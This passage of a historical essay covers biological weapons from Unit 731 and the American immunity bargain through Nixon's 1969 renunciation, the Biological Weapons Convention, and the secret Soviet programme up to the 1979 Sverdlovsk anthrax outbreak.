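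Even complete records of deaths would not show how many the attacks caused. Plague and cholera both occurred naturally in China, and war spread disease by driving millions of people from their homes. Estimates of Chinese deaths from the war, famine and related hardships between 1931 and 1945 range from 10 to 30 million. Plague in a city that had never had it, soon after an aircraft dropped fleas there, points clearly to an attack, but cholera among refugees and soldiers in a war zone could have spread naturally.

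There is strong evidence that the attacks killed at least several hundred people in identified cities. A total in the tens of thousands is plausible if one or more regional epidemics began with an attack. A toll of 300,000 or more remains an allegation, which Xinhua reports without explaining how it was calculated.

### The American bargain

Most members of Unit 731 had escaped to Japan by early September 1945, and American investigators began questioning its officers that month. At first the investigators learned about weapons but not about the experiments on prisoners or the attacks. Kitano Masaji, who had commanded the unit for part of the war, later told Tsuneishi that Japan's intelligence chief had ordered him not to discuss either subject.

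The concealment failed at the end of 1946, when the Soviet Union told the Americans that it intended to prosecute people for the human experiments and the biological attacks. When the Americans questioned them again, Ishii and others confirmed the outline of the Soviet account. The Americans produced two more reports in 1947. In the second, Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor wrote that the results were valuable because American laboratories could not have obtained them, owing to "scruples attached to human experimentation".

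The United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, American intelligence and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not know the full extent or value of the data when they made the deal. They also decided against prosecuting Japan for using chemical weapons, which its army had done more than 2,000 times in China, because an investigation might have exposed the deal.

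Johnson (2021) contrasts this with the American-led trial of Nazi doctors. The United States held no equivalent trial for Unit 731. Many of the unit's doctors had distinguished careers. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities*, list university presidents, company presidents and heads of medical associations among them. They credit the American journalist John Powell with revealing the bargain in a 1981 article. In 2006 the bioethicist Jingbao Nie called on the United States to apologise and offer compensation. Other scholars replied that a full account might be worth more than an apology.

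### The Khabarovsk trial

The Soviet army had captured some of the men who did not reach Japan. Soviet officials interrogated them for about four years, according to Cathcart (2009) in *Against Invisible Enemies*. In December 1949 a military court in Khabarovsk tried twelve of them, including General Yamada Otozo, the last commander of the Kwantung Army. It convicted all twelve and gave them sentences of two to twenty-five years. One man killed himself shortly before he was due to go home, and the rest had returned to Japan by 1956.

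The Soviet government published the proceedings in 1950, and American officials dismissed the trial as propaganda. The indictment made the trial easier to dismiss because it presented germ warfare as part of a conspiracy with Hitler to rule the world. But the central accusations, that Unit 731 killed prisoners in experiments and attacked Chinese cities, match the American reports of 1947, then secret, and the Japanese papers that historians found later.

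For a long time the trial record was almost the only public source. Yang and Wang quote a 1967 Japanese history of science that called it the only source for the general course of events. This may partly explain why the Office of Technology Assessment was still hesitant in 1993 about what Japan had done.

### Japanese courts and newly released archives

In 1997, 180 Chinese plaintiffs sued the Japanese government in Tokyo over the attacks. The court ruled in 2002 that Unit 731 had used bacteriological weapons in China on the orders of army headquarters. This was the first such acknowledgement by a Japanese court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Group Speaks of Japanese WWII Germ Warfare Tests*. The judges refused the plaintiffs compensation of about $85,000 each, ruling that post-war treaties had settled the matter. The government continued to deny that its army had used biological agents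 in China. Yang and Wang report that the Tokyo High Court also confirmed the facts and rejected the claims. The litigation ended in 2007.

In August 2025 the Russian government released papers indicating that Japan had planned to attack the Soviet Union from Manchuria and had set up Unit 731 to prepare for germ warfare. *Russia's Documents show once again Japan's wartime bacterial warfare beyond doubt* (Ma, 2025) reports the Chinese Foreign Ministry's view that the papers left no room for denial. That December, China published Soviet interrogation records and letters that Russia had handed over. According to China Daily (2025), Soviet investigators had linked more than 200 people to Unit 731's crimes before choosing twelve for public trial.

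In August 2026 a museum at the Pingfan site released personnel files on 156 members of the Hailar branch. The files are forms that former soldiers filled in for Japan's welfare ministry after the war. Jin Shicheng, a researcher at the museum, found that the army had recruited men under the names of ordinary infantry units and then sent them to Unit 731 for three months' training. Soviet forces captured 145 of the 156, and a court in Khabarovsk tried four of them between April and September 1950, after the public trial had ended.

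## The American programme, its renunciation in 1969 and the Biological Weapons Convention

The United States had its own biological weapons programme while American investigators were bargaining for Unit 731's data. The programme lasted until 1969, when President Richard Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. His decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to outlaw possession of an entire class of weapons.

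### The wartime partnership

The United States began work on biological weapons later than its allies. In the autumn of 1941 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the National Academy of Sciences to study biological warfare, and in February 1942 an Academy committee recommended developing the weapons. Britain, whose biologists had been working at Porton Down since 1940, also pressed for this. President Franklin Roosevelt approved a programme later that year. George Merck, who ran a drug company, directed it from a civilian agency called the War Research Service. In the spring of 1943 the Army opened laboratories at Camp Detrick in Maryland, later renamed Fort Detrick.

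Canada's part owed much to Frederick Banting, the co-discoverer of insulin, who in the first months of the war had urged his government to study germ warfare. Canada had the empty land that Britain lacked, and the two countries set up a testing ground on the prairie at Suffield, in Alberta. On Grosse Île, a former quarantine station in the St Lawrence River, Canadian and American scientists produced anthrax and worked on a vaccine against rinderpest, a cattle plague.

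The partnership's most lasting damage was in Scotland. In 1942 and 1943 scientists from Porton Down exploded anthrax bombs near tethered sheep on Gruinard, a small uninhabited island off the Highland coast. A carcass drifted to the mainland and started an outbreak among farm animals. Officials compensated the owners and spread a story that a Greek ship had thrown the carcass overboard. Because anthrax spores can survive for decades in soil, the government kept people off the island for almost half a century. In 1981 activists demanding a clean-up left soil at Porton Down that they said came from Gruinard. Contractors disinfected the island in 1986, and in 1990 a defence minister took down the warning sign.

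In 1944 Winston Churchill approved an order for half a million anthrax bombs from the United States, in case Germany used biological weapons first. The Americans prepared a factory near Terre Haute, Indiana, but the war ended before it had filled any bombs. The American public learned of the programme only in January 1946.

### The Cold War programme

The Army and Air Force expanded the programme during the Korean War, while China and North Korea accused the United States of attacking them with germs. By 1954 the Army was producing agents at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. It did most of its research at Detrick and much of its testing at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah.

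During the programme the Army made seven agents into weapons. Four were the bacteria that cause anthrax, tularaemia, brucellosis and Q fever, and one was the Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, which mosquitoes carry between horses and people. The other two were botulinum toxin and a staphylococcal toxin that causes severe food poisoning. Anthrax and botulinum toxin could kill on a large scale, while planners valued agents such as Q fever mostly for making soldiers too ill to fight. The Army also stored plant diseases, including wheat rust, for attacking crops. Living agents decay, and replacing the wheat rust alone cost $800,000 a year.

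Official policy on using these weapons loosened in the 1950s. Eisenhower allowed commanders to consider chemical and biological weapons in a general war, provided the president approved, according to *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), which reprints government papers from the Eisenhower to the Carter years. In the 1960s the programme shifted its emphasis from lethal to incapacitating agents.

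The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson called the American programme "very extensive" in an interview for PBS's *Plague War*, and its laboratories, factory and test sites support that description. But in 1969 General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the stockpiles came to pounds rather than tons. About 80 per cent of the programme was research, development and testing. Wheeler's main point was that Pine Bluff could start producing agents within thirty days, whereas reopening it after a closure would take two to three years.

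### Trials on an uninformed public

Without telling residents, Army scientists tested how vulnerable American cities were to biological attack. They released bacteria they considered harmless near San Francisco in September 1950 and in the New York subway in 1966. In 1951 they exposed workers at a naval supply centre in Norfolk, Virginia, to a fungus, partly to learn whether black people were more susceptible to it.

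The San Francisco test became public in 1976, and the next year the Army told a Senate subcommittee that it had carried out 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969. Edward Nevin's family then sued the government. Nevin had died in a San Francisco hospital weeks after the 1950 test, one of eleven patients there infected with a species of bacteria that the Army had released. The trial judge ruled against the family, finding that they had not proved the Army's bacteria responsible, and the appeal court held that the law protected the government from such a claim.

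The military ran another series of tests between 1962 and 1973, many of them at sea. Some used real disease agents. Nearly six thousand service members took part in the shipboard tests, many without knowing what the tests involved. The Pentagon began to release details only around 2000, after veterans pressed for them. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, found no clear evidence of specific long-term harm, although participants had died of heart disease somewhat more often than comparable sailors.

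Britain also experimented at sea. In 1952 a trawler, the *Carella*, sailed into a trial of plague bacteria off the Scottish island of Lewis. The Navy shadowed the boat and listened for distress calls but did not warn the crew, none of whom fell ill. The men's families learned of the trial decades later.

The Army's experiments on Seventh-day Adventist soldiers, known as Project Whitecoat, raise a subtler problem because the men had volunteered. Many Adventists refused to bear arms but were willing to do medical service. They agreed to be infected with diseases such as Q fever and tularaemia, and doctors treated them with antibiotics. It is less clear that they understood the results could also help the Army design weapons. Wampler's guide to the declassified papers, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), quotes the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin,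 who was married to Meselson, calling the whole experimental record "dismaying".

Most of these disclosures came after 1969, so they cannot explain Nixon's decision. The public anger he faced was about chemicals. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near Dugway after a nerve gas test.

### The campaign against a cheap weapon

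Meselson had been arguing against biological weapons for several years. He told Congress that his concern began in the summer of 1963, when he was a consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in Washington. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick and seeing a seven-storey building with false windows. His guide, a colonel, told him that the Army made anthrax spores there because they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson concluded that the United States should want strategic weapons to remain so expensive that hardly anyone else could afford them.

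By 1966 Meselson was arguing publicly that American policy could only encourage other countries to build chemical and biological weapons (Matthews, *Meselson Says U.S. Policy Spurs Propagation of Biological Weaponry*, 1966). Supporters of the weapons replied that they could make war more humane by incapacitating soldiers instead of killing them (The Harvard Crimson, *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*, 1966).

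### Nixon's review

Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons on 30 April 1969 because he expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, ordered the study on 28 May. The Pentagon was slow to contribute, and the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the official papers, records that Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October.

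Two scientists outside the government, Meselson and the biochemist Paul Doty, chaired a meeting of 29 experts in Massachusetts on 25 July, and the president of the Salk Institute sent Kissinger an account of it (Slater, 1969). The group judged that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, but that having some chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable while the Soviet Union had them. James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the United States renounce biological weapons on its own and reserve the right to answer a biological attack by other means. The list of participants included Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff, who also worked on the government's study.

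The president's scientific advisers had reached a similar view that summer. In October, Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger to support ending all offensive work and destroying the stocks.

The officials set out four choices. The country could keep both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, or only incapacitating ones. It could keep no weapons but continue research for both attack and defence, or restrict research to defence. Each successive choice cost less but made it harder to rebuild an arsenal.

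The sharpest argument came on 30 October, when senior officials met in the White House Situation Room. Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep a full capability. *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the National Security Council's minutes, records that he imagined using an incapacitating agent to capture an island. Kissinger asked whether the agent would kill people who were already weak. Vannoy conceded that it would cause some deaths, possibly among children, the elderly and the sick. Ronald Spiers said that the State Department's staff would recommend opposing the Joint Chiefs, although he could also imagine circumstances in which the United States might use biological weapons first.

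By 17 November every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported research for defence only. Nixon met the National Security Council the next day and opened by calling the matter a "difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". Wheeler first argued for keeping the stockpile, then admitted that the Chiefs did not "feel as strongly" about biological weapons as about chemical ones and would accept a small defensive programme. William Rogers, the Secretary of State, said there was not much disagreement.

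On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States renounced all methods of biological warfare, would dispose of its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He also promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. According to the official record, he spoke to the press at the White House after a breakfast with members of Congress, though Wampler places the announcement at Fort Detrick.

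That evening Meselson telephoned Kissinger to say how pleased he was. Kissinger told him that Meselson's paper had been useful and that working quietly had made it hard for opponents to organise. Newspapers liked the idea that a Harvard friendship had changed policy. The New York Times described the two men as close friends and neighbours, but Meselson wrote to Kissinger that he did not know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. Meselson did influence the decision, but his influence is hard to separate from that of Laird and the president's scientific advisers, who wanted the same result.

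### How well the reasons hold up

Nixon told the public that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. In private, the National Security Council staff had argued more narrowly that commanders could not count on the effects or confine them to a target, and that victims would take days to fall ill. These were strong objections to using the weapons on a battlefield but weaker as a general judgement, since Vannoy said that the weapons would be highly effective against civilians. Vincent McRae of the White House science office admitted that there was little evidence of how well they would work even in the island scenario.

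Nixon's warning about global epidemics did not fit the American arsenal well, because none of the seven agents spreads readily from person to person. The encephalitis virus could have started a regional outbreak through mosquitoes. The warning applied better to smallpox or to agents that other countries might choose.

Officials also argued that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. If an enemy attacked with germs, an American counterattack in kind would come too late. DuBridge estimated that the first illnesses might take two weeks to appear and that retaliation might take two more. Vannoy answered that a president might want a less destructive choice than nuclear war, and that a future nuclear arms treaty could leave the United States facing a strong Soviet biological force with nothing to match it. His case depended on biological weapons being usable for a limited reply, which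 their delayed effects made doubtful.

Nuclear deterrence requires knowing who attacked. Kissinger's staff acknowledged that the United States might never detect a secret attack or identify the attacker, and that it could then do little beyond taking public health measures and improving its warning devices. Biological weapons would not have solved this problem, since retaliating with them also requires knowing who attacked. The argument from nuclear deterrence also gave states without nuclear weapons no reason to give up biological ones, and a worldwide ban would need their support.

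The government also applied the argument inconsistently. Kissinger thought it inconceivable that the United States would rely on chemical weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe, yet Nixon kept them.

Meselson's argument about how cheap biological weapons are hardly appears in the secret papers. The options paper of 10 November listed three objections to lethal biological weapons: uncertain control, no clear need for them as a deterrent, and less freedom to support arms control. It did not list the danger that other countries would copy them. Kissinger came closest to raising it on 30 October, when he asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. He also remarked that the low priority of the American programme was "a form of tacit arms control".

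Of the three arguments, Meselson's gives a nuclear power the best reason to want a worldwide ban, but it is also the hardest to test. The number of states with programmes rose after 1969, so the American example did not stop everyone. But nobody can know how many more would have started if the richest country in the world had gone on advertising the weapons' value. Renunciation also could not remove the knowledge that a cheap weapon was possible, which The Harvard Crimson had argued in 1966 gives people more reason to try to make one.

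Politics also mattered. Laird told the council that opponents of biological weapons were turning against chemical weapons too, and he wanted to give up the biological weapons to save the chemical ones. Mauroni thinks this failed, because Congress continued to treat the two together and obstructed new chemical weapons. Nixon enjoyed the political credit, and the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. The decision was unusually easy because the stock was small and his generals were not prepared to fight to keep it.

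### What the renunciation left open

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Kissinger's secret order behind the announcement, allowed research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents needed to work out a defence. Nixon's public statement had mentioned only defensive measures such as immunisation and safety. It was hard to settle how much offensive work defence required. Vannoy had argued that the military could not test its defences without weapons to test them against, whereas McRae thought that defensive research could do without the engineering needed for mass production. The Convention later left the boundary between defensive and offensive research undefined.

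The 1969 renunciation also left the status of toxins unsettled, because the Army could claim that they were chemical weapons and keep them. In January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper arguing that the government should treat them as biological weapons, and in February Nixon renounced them as well. The Army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973.

In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church discovered that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small store of toxins in defiance of the order. Wampler's account of the hearings also lists anthrax and smallpox among the agency's materials. Nobody has shown that officials kept the store as the basis for a new military programme, but its discovery made it easier for other governments to doubt the renunciation. Wampler suggests that such disclosures and the continuing secret research helped persuade Soviet leaders that the Americans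 had never stopped their programme.

### From the British draft to the treaty

Britain, which had abandoned its own offensive work in the 1950s, had already presented a draft treaty banning biological weapons at the disarmament talks in Geneva on 10 July 1969. Agreement on chemical weapons looked distant because armies had used gas and several governments regarded their stocks as a necessary deterrent, so British diplomats wanted to deal with biological weapons separately. The draft would have banned the use of biological weapons as well as their possession, and prohibited research aimed at producing them. It also provided for the United Nations Secretary-General to investigate complaints of use.

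The proposal had few supporters at first. Spiers told the meeting of 30 October that other countries disliked it mainly because it separated biological from chemical weapons. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty on both, and many neutral states feared that if governments settled the easier problem of biological weapons, they would neglect the harder one of chemical weapons. Nixon's announcement gave the British draft the support of a superpower, although he endorsed only its "principles and objectives" and wanted to clarify the details.

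The Soviet Union changed its position on 30 March 1971, when it presented a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. Its reasons remain uncertain, but talks on chemical weapons had stalled and Soviet leaders wanted agreements with the West. They may also have thought they had little to lose by signing, because nobody proposed to inspect Soviet laboratories. The government secretly expanded its programme after it signed.

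American and Soviet negotiators then agreed a common text, which they presented as separate but identical drafts on 5 August 1971. They dropped the ban on use, which Soviet diplomats argued would weaken the Geneva Protocol by repeating its ban. They also dropped the ban on research and the provision for investigations by the Secretary-General. The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the text in December by 110 votes to none.

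The Convention opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972, and Nixon sent it to the Senate on 10 August. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Byron, 2012) quotes him as saying that it would help devote biology to "the service of mankind". The Senate took more than two years to approve it. State Department editors later wrote that Nixon's 1969 announcement was meant to prepare the way for ratifying the Geneva Protocol, but that treaty was also delayed, largely because senators and officials disagreed about tear gas and herbicides. The Convention came into force on 26 March 1975.

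### What the Convention requires

Under Article I, the convention's central promise, parties may never "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" a biological agent or toxin unless its type and quantity suit a protective or other peaceful purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A hospital may keep botulinum toxin to treat muscle disorders, and a vaccine factory may grow anthrax bacteria. The same material becomes illegal if its holder intends it for a weapon or has far more than a peaceful purpose could explain. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

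The general purpose criterion covers even agents that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972, whereas a list of forbidden diseases would have gone out of date. It also permits medical uses. Its weakness is that an outsider must judge intention. The treaty does not specify permitted quantities or how much offensive knowledge a defensive programme may seek. It does not forbid research as such.

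Under Article II, each party had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy its stocks or divert them to peaceful use. States that joined later took on the same duty, but no one was responsible for confirming that parties had carried it out.

Article III forbids a party to transfer such weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" or to help a state or international organisation obtain them. Article IV requires each government to prevent the banned activities on its own territory. Governments have been slow to pass criminal laws to do this. Britain passed an act in 1974, but the United States did not make private possession of a biological weapon a specific federal crime until 1990.

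If one party suspects another of a breach, Article V commits them to consult and cooperate to solve the problem. Article VI allows a party to complain to the United Nations Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and obliges all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. This arrangement is weakest in the most important cases, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, all had permanent seats on the Council and could veto an investigation of themselves or their allies.

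Under Article VII, the parties promise to help another party if the Security Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger. The article does not specify what help they should give or who should organise it.

Article IX commits the parties to continue negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, a concession to the states that had wanted one treaty to cover both kinds of weapon. Those negotiations finished more than twenty years later. Article X gives the parties a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. This right is in tension with Article III, because the same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons. Poorer countries have often complained that export controls deny them this exchange, and supplier governments reply that the controls carry out Article III.

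The Convention lasts indefinitely, although a party may withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Because Article I omits the word "use", some lawyers worried that the treaty banned only possession. In 1996 the parties agreed that it effectively bans use as well, since nobody can use a weapon without first acquiring or keeping it.

### Why the treaty has no inspections

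Technical difficulty was part of the reason. On 30 October 1969 Vannoy said that without on-site inspections the United States had "zero capability" to determine whether a country could produce biological weapons, and the CIA representative agreed. Kissinger added that telling an offensive plant from a defensive one would require very intrusive inspection. Missile silos are large and have no civilian use, but a weapons laboratory might look like any other microbiology laboratory.

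The Soviet Union had long refused to allow foreign inspectors on its territory, and the Americans did not much want them either. When Kissinger asked whether such inspections would bother the United States, Spiers replied that there would be "complications".

Nixon's decision also made verification less pressing, as William Cargo of the State Department observed, because the country had limited itself to research. Having already given up its weapons, the United States would lose nothing under a treaty that others might break, and it could gain something if they complied. Some officials resisted this reasoning because accepting one unverifiable treaty might make it harder to reject others, and Kissinger warned Nixon of their concern.

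The American position therefore depended on the belief that biological weapons had little military use, so a country that cheated would gain little. This was a reasonable inference from American planning, but it assumed that Soviet planners had reached the same conclusion. Intelligence could not support that assumption. Richard Helms, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, had prepared to tell the council in November 1969 that knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited".

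France abstained in the General Assembly vote on the Convention and refused to sign it because it did not provide for inspections. France banned biological weapons by its own law in June 1972 but joined the Convention only in 1984.

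## The secret Soviet programme and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

France's objection to a treaty without inspections soon proved sound. After signing the Convention, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Leitenberg's statement to the United States Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the programme's expansion at the end of 1971, around the time the United Nations endorsed the treaty. The offensive programme became illegal in 1975, when the Convention took effect.

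Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the fullest history of the programme in 2012. They relied on interviews with former weapons scientists, memoirs and Russian journalism because the Soviet papers on the leadership's decisions are still secret. Nearly all the scientists interviewed had worked in the civilian half of the programme. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) points out that even the managers among them had too low a clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Their evidence is therefore much better on what the laboratories did than on why Soviet leaders wanted the programme.

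### The programme before 1970

Some sources date the start of the programme to 1925, when Yakov Fishman, the new head of the army's chemical agency, set up a small laboratory in Moscow. Others date it to 1928, when he reported that the laboratory's work had shown biological warfare to be feasible, and the military leadership secretly ordered a full programme for both attack and defence.

In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of the army's main institute, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow to report on his work and infected two other people, and all three died. The government moved the institute to an island in a lake, far from the capital. In the same years Stalin's secret police arrested many microbiologists and made some continue their research as prisoners. Fishman was also purged.

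After the Second World War the Soviet Union learned about biological weapons from Japanese and American sources. The Red Army had captured members of Japan's Unit 731, and Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American wartime programme, published an article and a book on the subject. Some veterans of the Soviet programme told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Rosebury's publications did more than anything else to persuade their government to expand the work in the 1950s. The Defence Ministry had its main institute at Kirov, east of Moscow, and opened one for viruses at Zagorsk, near Moscow, and another at Sverdlovsk in the Urals. It tested weapons on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Zilinskas blames one of these tests for a fatal outbreak of smallpox in the port of Aralsk in the early 1970s.

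By the late 1960s the programme had achieved so little that the military command thought of closing it, according to Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in it. Most generals believed that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, and had banned the teaching of his opponents' theories. The ban lasted until 1964.

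### Why the Soviet Union expanded the programme

Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov did most to rescue the Soviet programme. Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist who had entered the Academy of Sciences in his thirties, advised the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee. He knew that Western biologists were learning to transfer genes between organisms and that Soviet laboratories were far behind. Smirnov, an army doctor who had organised the evacuation of about 100,000 wounded soldiers from Kharkov during the Second World War, ran the military programme and believed strongly in its value.

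Ovchinnikov appears to have promoted biological weapons to get money for biology. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who later defected, Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that the new biology was vital to national defence. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum himself but had heard of it from friends in the Academy. Former colleagues also remembered Ovchinnikov saying that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas says the remark may be apocryphal. Almost all the veterans he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the programme's expansion. A secret order of 1971 gave biotechnology high military priority, and a second order in 1974 promoted it in medicine, farming and industry.

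The generals' reasons are harder to establish. The generals tended to copy any new American technology, and they were worried about China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought China was the intended target. Zilinskas also suggests that planners may have wanted biological weapons for use against Americans who survived a nuclear war. Leitenberg's evidence makes that less likely, at least for the weapons that existed. He found that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and found no proof of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. He concludes the targets must have been in Europe and China.

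The veterans may emphasise scientific ambition partly because they were scientists, who would have known more about Ovchinnikov's lobbying than about debates in the General Staff. The military archives that could show the General Staff's side are closed.

### Did Soviet leaders believe the American renunciation?

At briefings, the KGB told scientists from the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States had only pretended to give up biological weapons. Everyone from these laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended such briefings. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that his visit had been superficial.

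Both facts date from after the decision, however, and the briefings show only what the KGB wanted its scientists to think. Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence knew from their own reports that the American programme had ended, and may not have passed this on. The 1975 discovery of the Central Intelligence Agency's hidden toxins also came too late to explain a decision taken by 1971. At most it could have strengthened an existing belief that the American programme continued.

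The United States had itself given the Soviets one reason to doubt that it had ended its offensive programme. From 1965 the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the Americans were secretly continuing their offensive work. The White House and the Central Intelligence Agency learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

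Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their book that the deception may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not influenced the larger decision to violate the Convention. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, and noted that the Central Committee papers he had seen never mention the American messages. Those papers begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision, so the omission proves little, and the interviews are better evidence. The deception may still have encouraged the anthrax work without causing the wider breach.

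Because there were no inspectors, Soviet leaders could rely on secrecy. They restricted knowledge of the programme more tightly than knowledge of nuclear weapons because the treaty was about to make it illegal, which also left fewer officials who could object. Brezhnev took little interest in military detail and left such matters to the Defence Ministry. But a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, so the Soviet Union gave up one of the main benefits governments usually claim for weapons of mass destruction.

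### Biopreparat and the anti-plague institutes

The enlarged programme included the Defence Ministry's institutes, parts of the agriculture and health ministries, and a new organisation called Biopreparat. Biopreparat appeared to be a civilian enterprise that researched and produced pharmaceuticals, but it took its orders from the Defence Ministry's new 15th Directorate, which Smirnov headed until 1985. The disguise was convincing because the Soviet Union had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements.

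Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, as well as the test island. At least seven or eight were factories that could start mass production if a major war seemed likely. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents as weapons. Its stocks still consisted of ordinary strains of bacteria and viruses, even though genetic engineering had been the justification for expanding the programme.

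Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history, puts the programme's staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. Far fewer were weapons specialists; the Federation of American Scientists estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 of Biopreparat's scientists were experts on deadly diseases. Most people working on Biopreparat's projects did not know what the projects were for. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how officials gave every secret activity a cover story, known as a "legend". If a local official asked what a Biopreparat institute was doing, the staff would say it was defensive research and therefore secret. An outsider who discovered work on a dangerous virus would be told it was for a vaccine.

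The explanation was credible because the Soviet Union did have a large defensive programme. Much of it took place in the anti-plague system, a network of institutes and field stations under the Health Ministry that protected the population from plague and other dangerous diseases. From the 1960s the network also led the work on defence against biological attack. It had a smaller part in the offensive programme. According to *Stories of the Soviet Anti-Plague System* (Mahoney, Toppin and Zilinskas, 2013), the institutes trained weapons scientists to work safely, sent them especially virulent cultures, and in a few cases did weapons work themselves.

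Most anti-plague scientists knew nothing about this. They studied wild rodents in remote places to prevent epidemics, while the Defence Ministry monitored their findings and took what it wanted. Domaradskij, who directed two of the institutes before he moved to Biopreparat, and a colleague described how KGB men once broke into a scientist's office safe in Rostov and stole his notes on plague. The research was dual-use, since it could help a doctor or a weapons designer, and the scientist might not know which.

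### The outbreak of April 1979

Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, was a city of 1.2 million people. Its military institute stood in the south of the city in Compound 19, an army site that also contained flats for about 5,000 residents. In the first days of April 1979, people in the southern districts began to fall ill with fever, coughs and difficulty breathing. Those who died did so an average of three days after their first symptoms.

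Doctors identified anthrax on 11 April. Medical teams visited patients' homes and gave antibiotics to their families, and clinics vaccinated about four-fifths of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Officials warned the public about uninspected meat, and they burned meat confiscated at checkpoints. They also sent fire brigades to wash buildings and trees, which made little sense if the danger was in the food. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the army did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what had happened.

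News of the outbreak reached the West in the autumn of 1979, and newspapers reported it early in 1980. American officials said that anthrax had escaped from the military site. Articles in Soviet medical and veterinary journals instead reported that cattle and sheep south of the city had caught the disease, and that people had become ill from eating their meat or handling the animals.

The Soviet explanation was plausible. Anthrax had occurred in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and animals had died that spring. New human cases had appeared for about six weeks. Doctors believed that inhaled anthrax took only two to six days to cause symptoms, so contaminated meat seemed a better explanation than a single leak. The American government was also accusing Soviet allies of using toxins in South-East Asia, on evidence that independent scientists were discrediting.

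Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned for the American renunciation, wanted to investigate in person. In 1986 he asked the head of the Pugwash Conferences, an international network of scientists concerned with arms control, to help him get permission, as he recorded in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986). Soviet officials let him come to Moscow to talk to four doctors who had dealt with the epidemic. Two years later Soviet physicians presented their case in the United States. They described 96 patients, 79 with intestinal anthrax and 17 with the skin form. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases.

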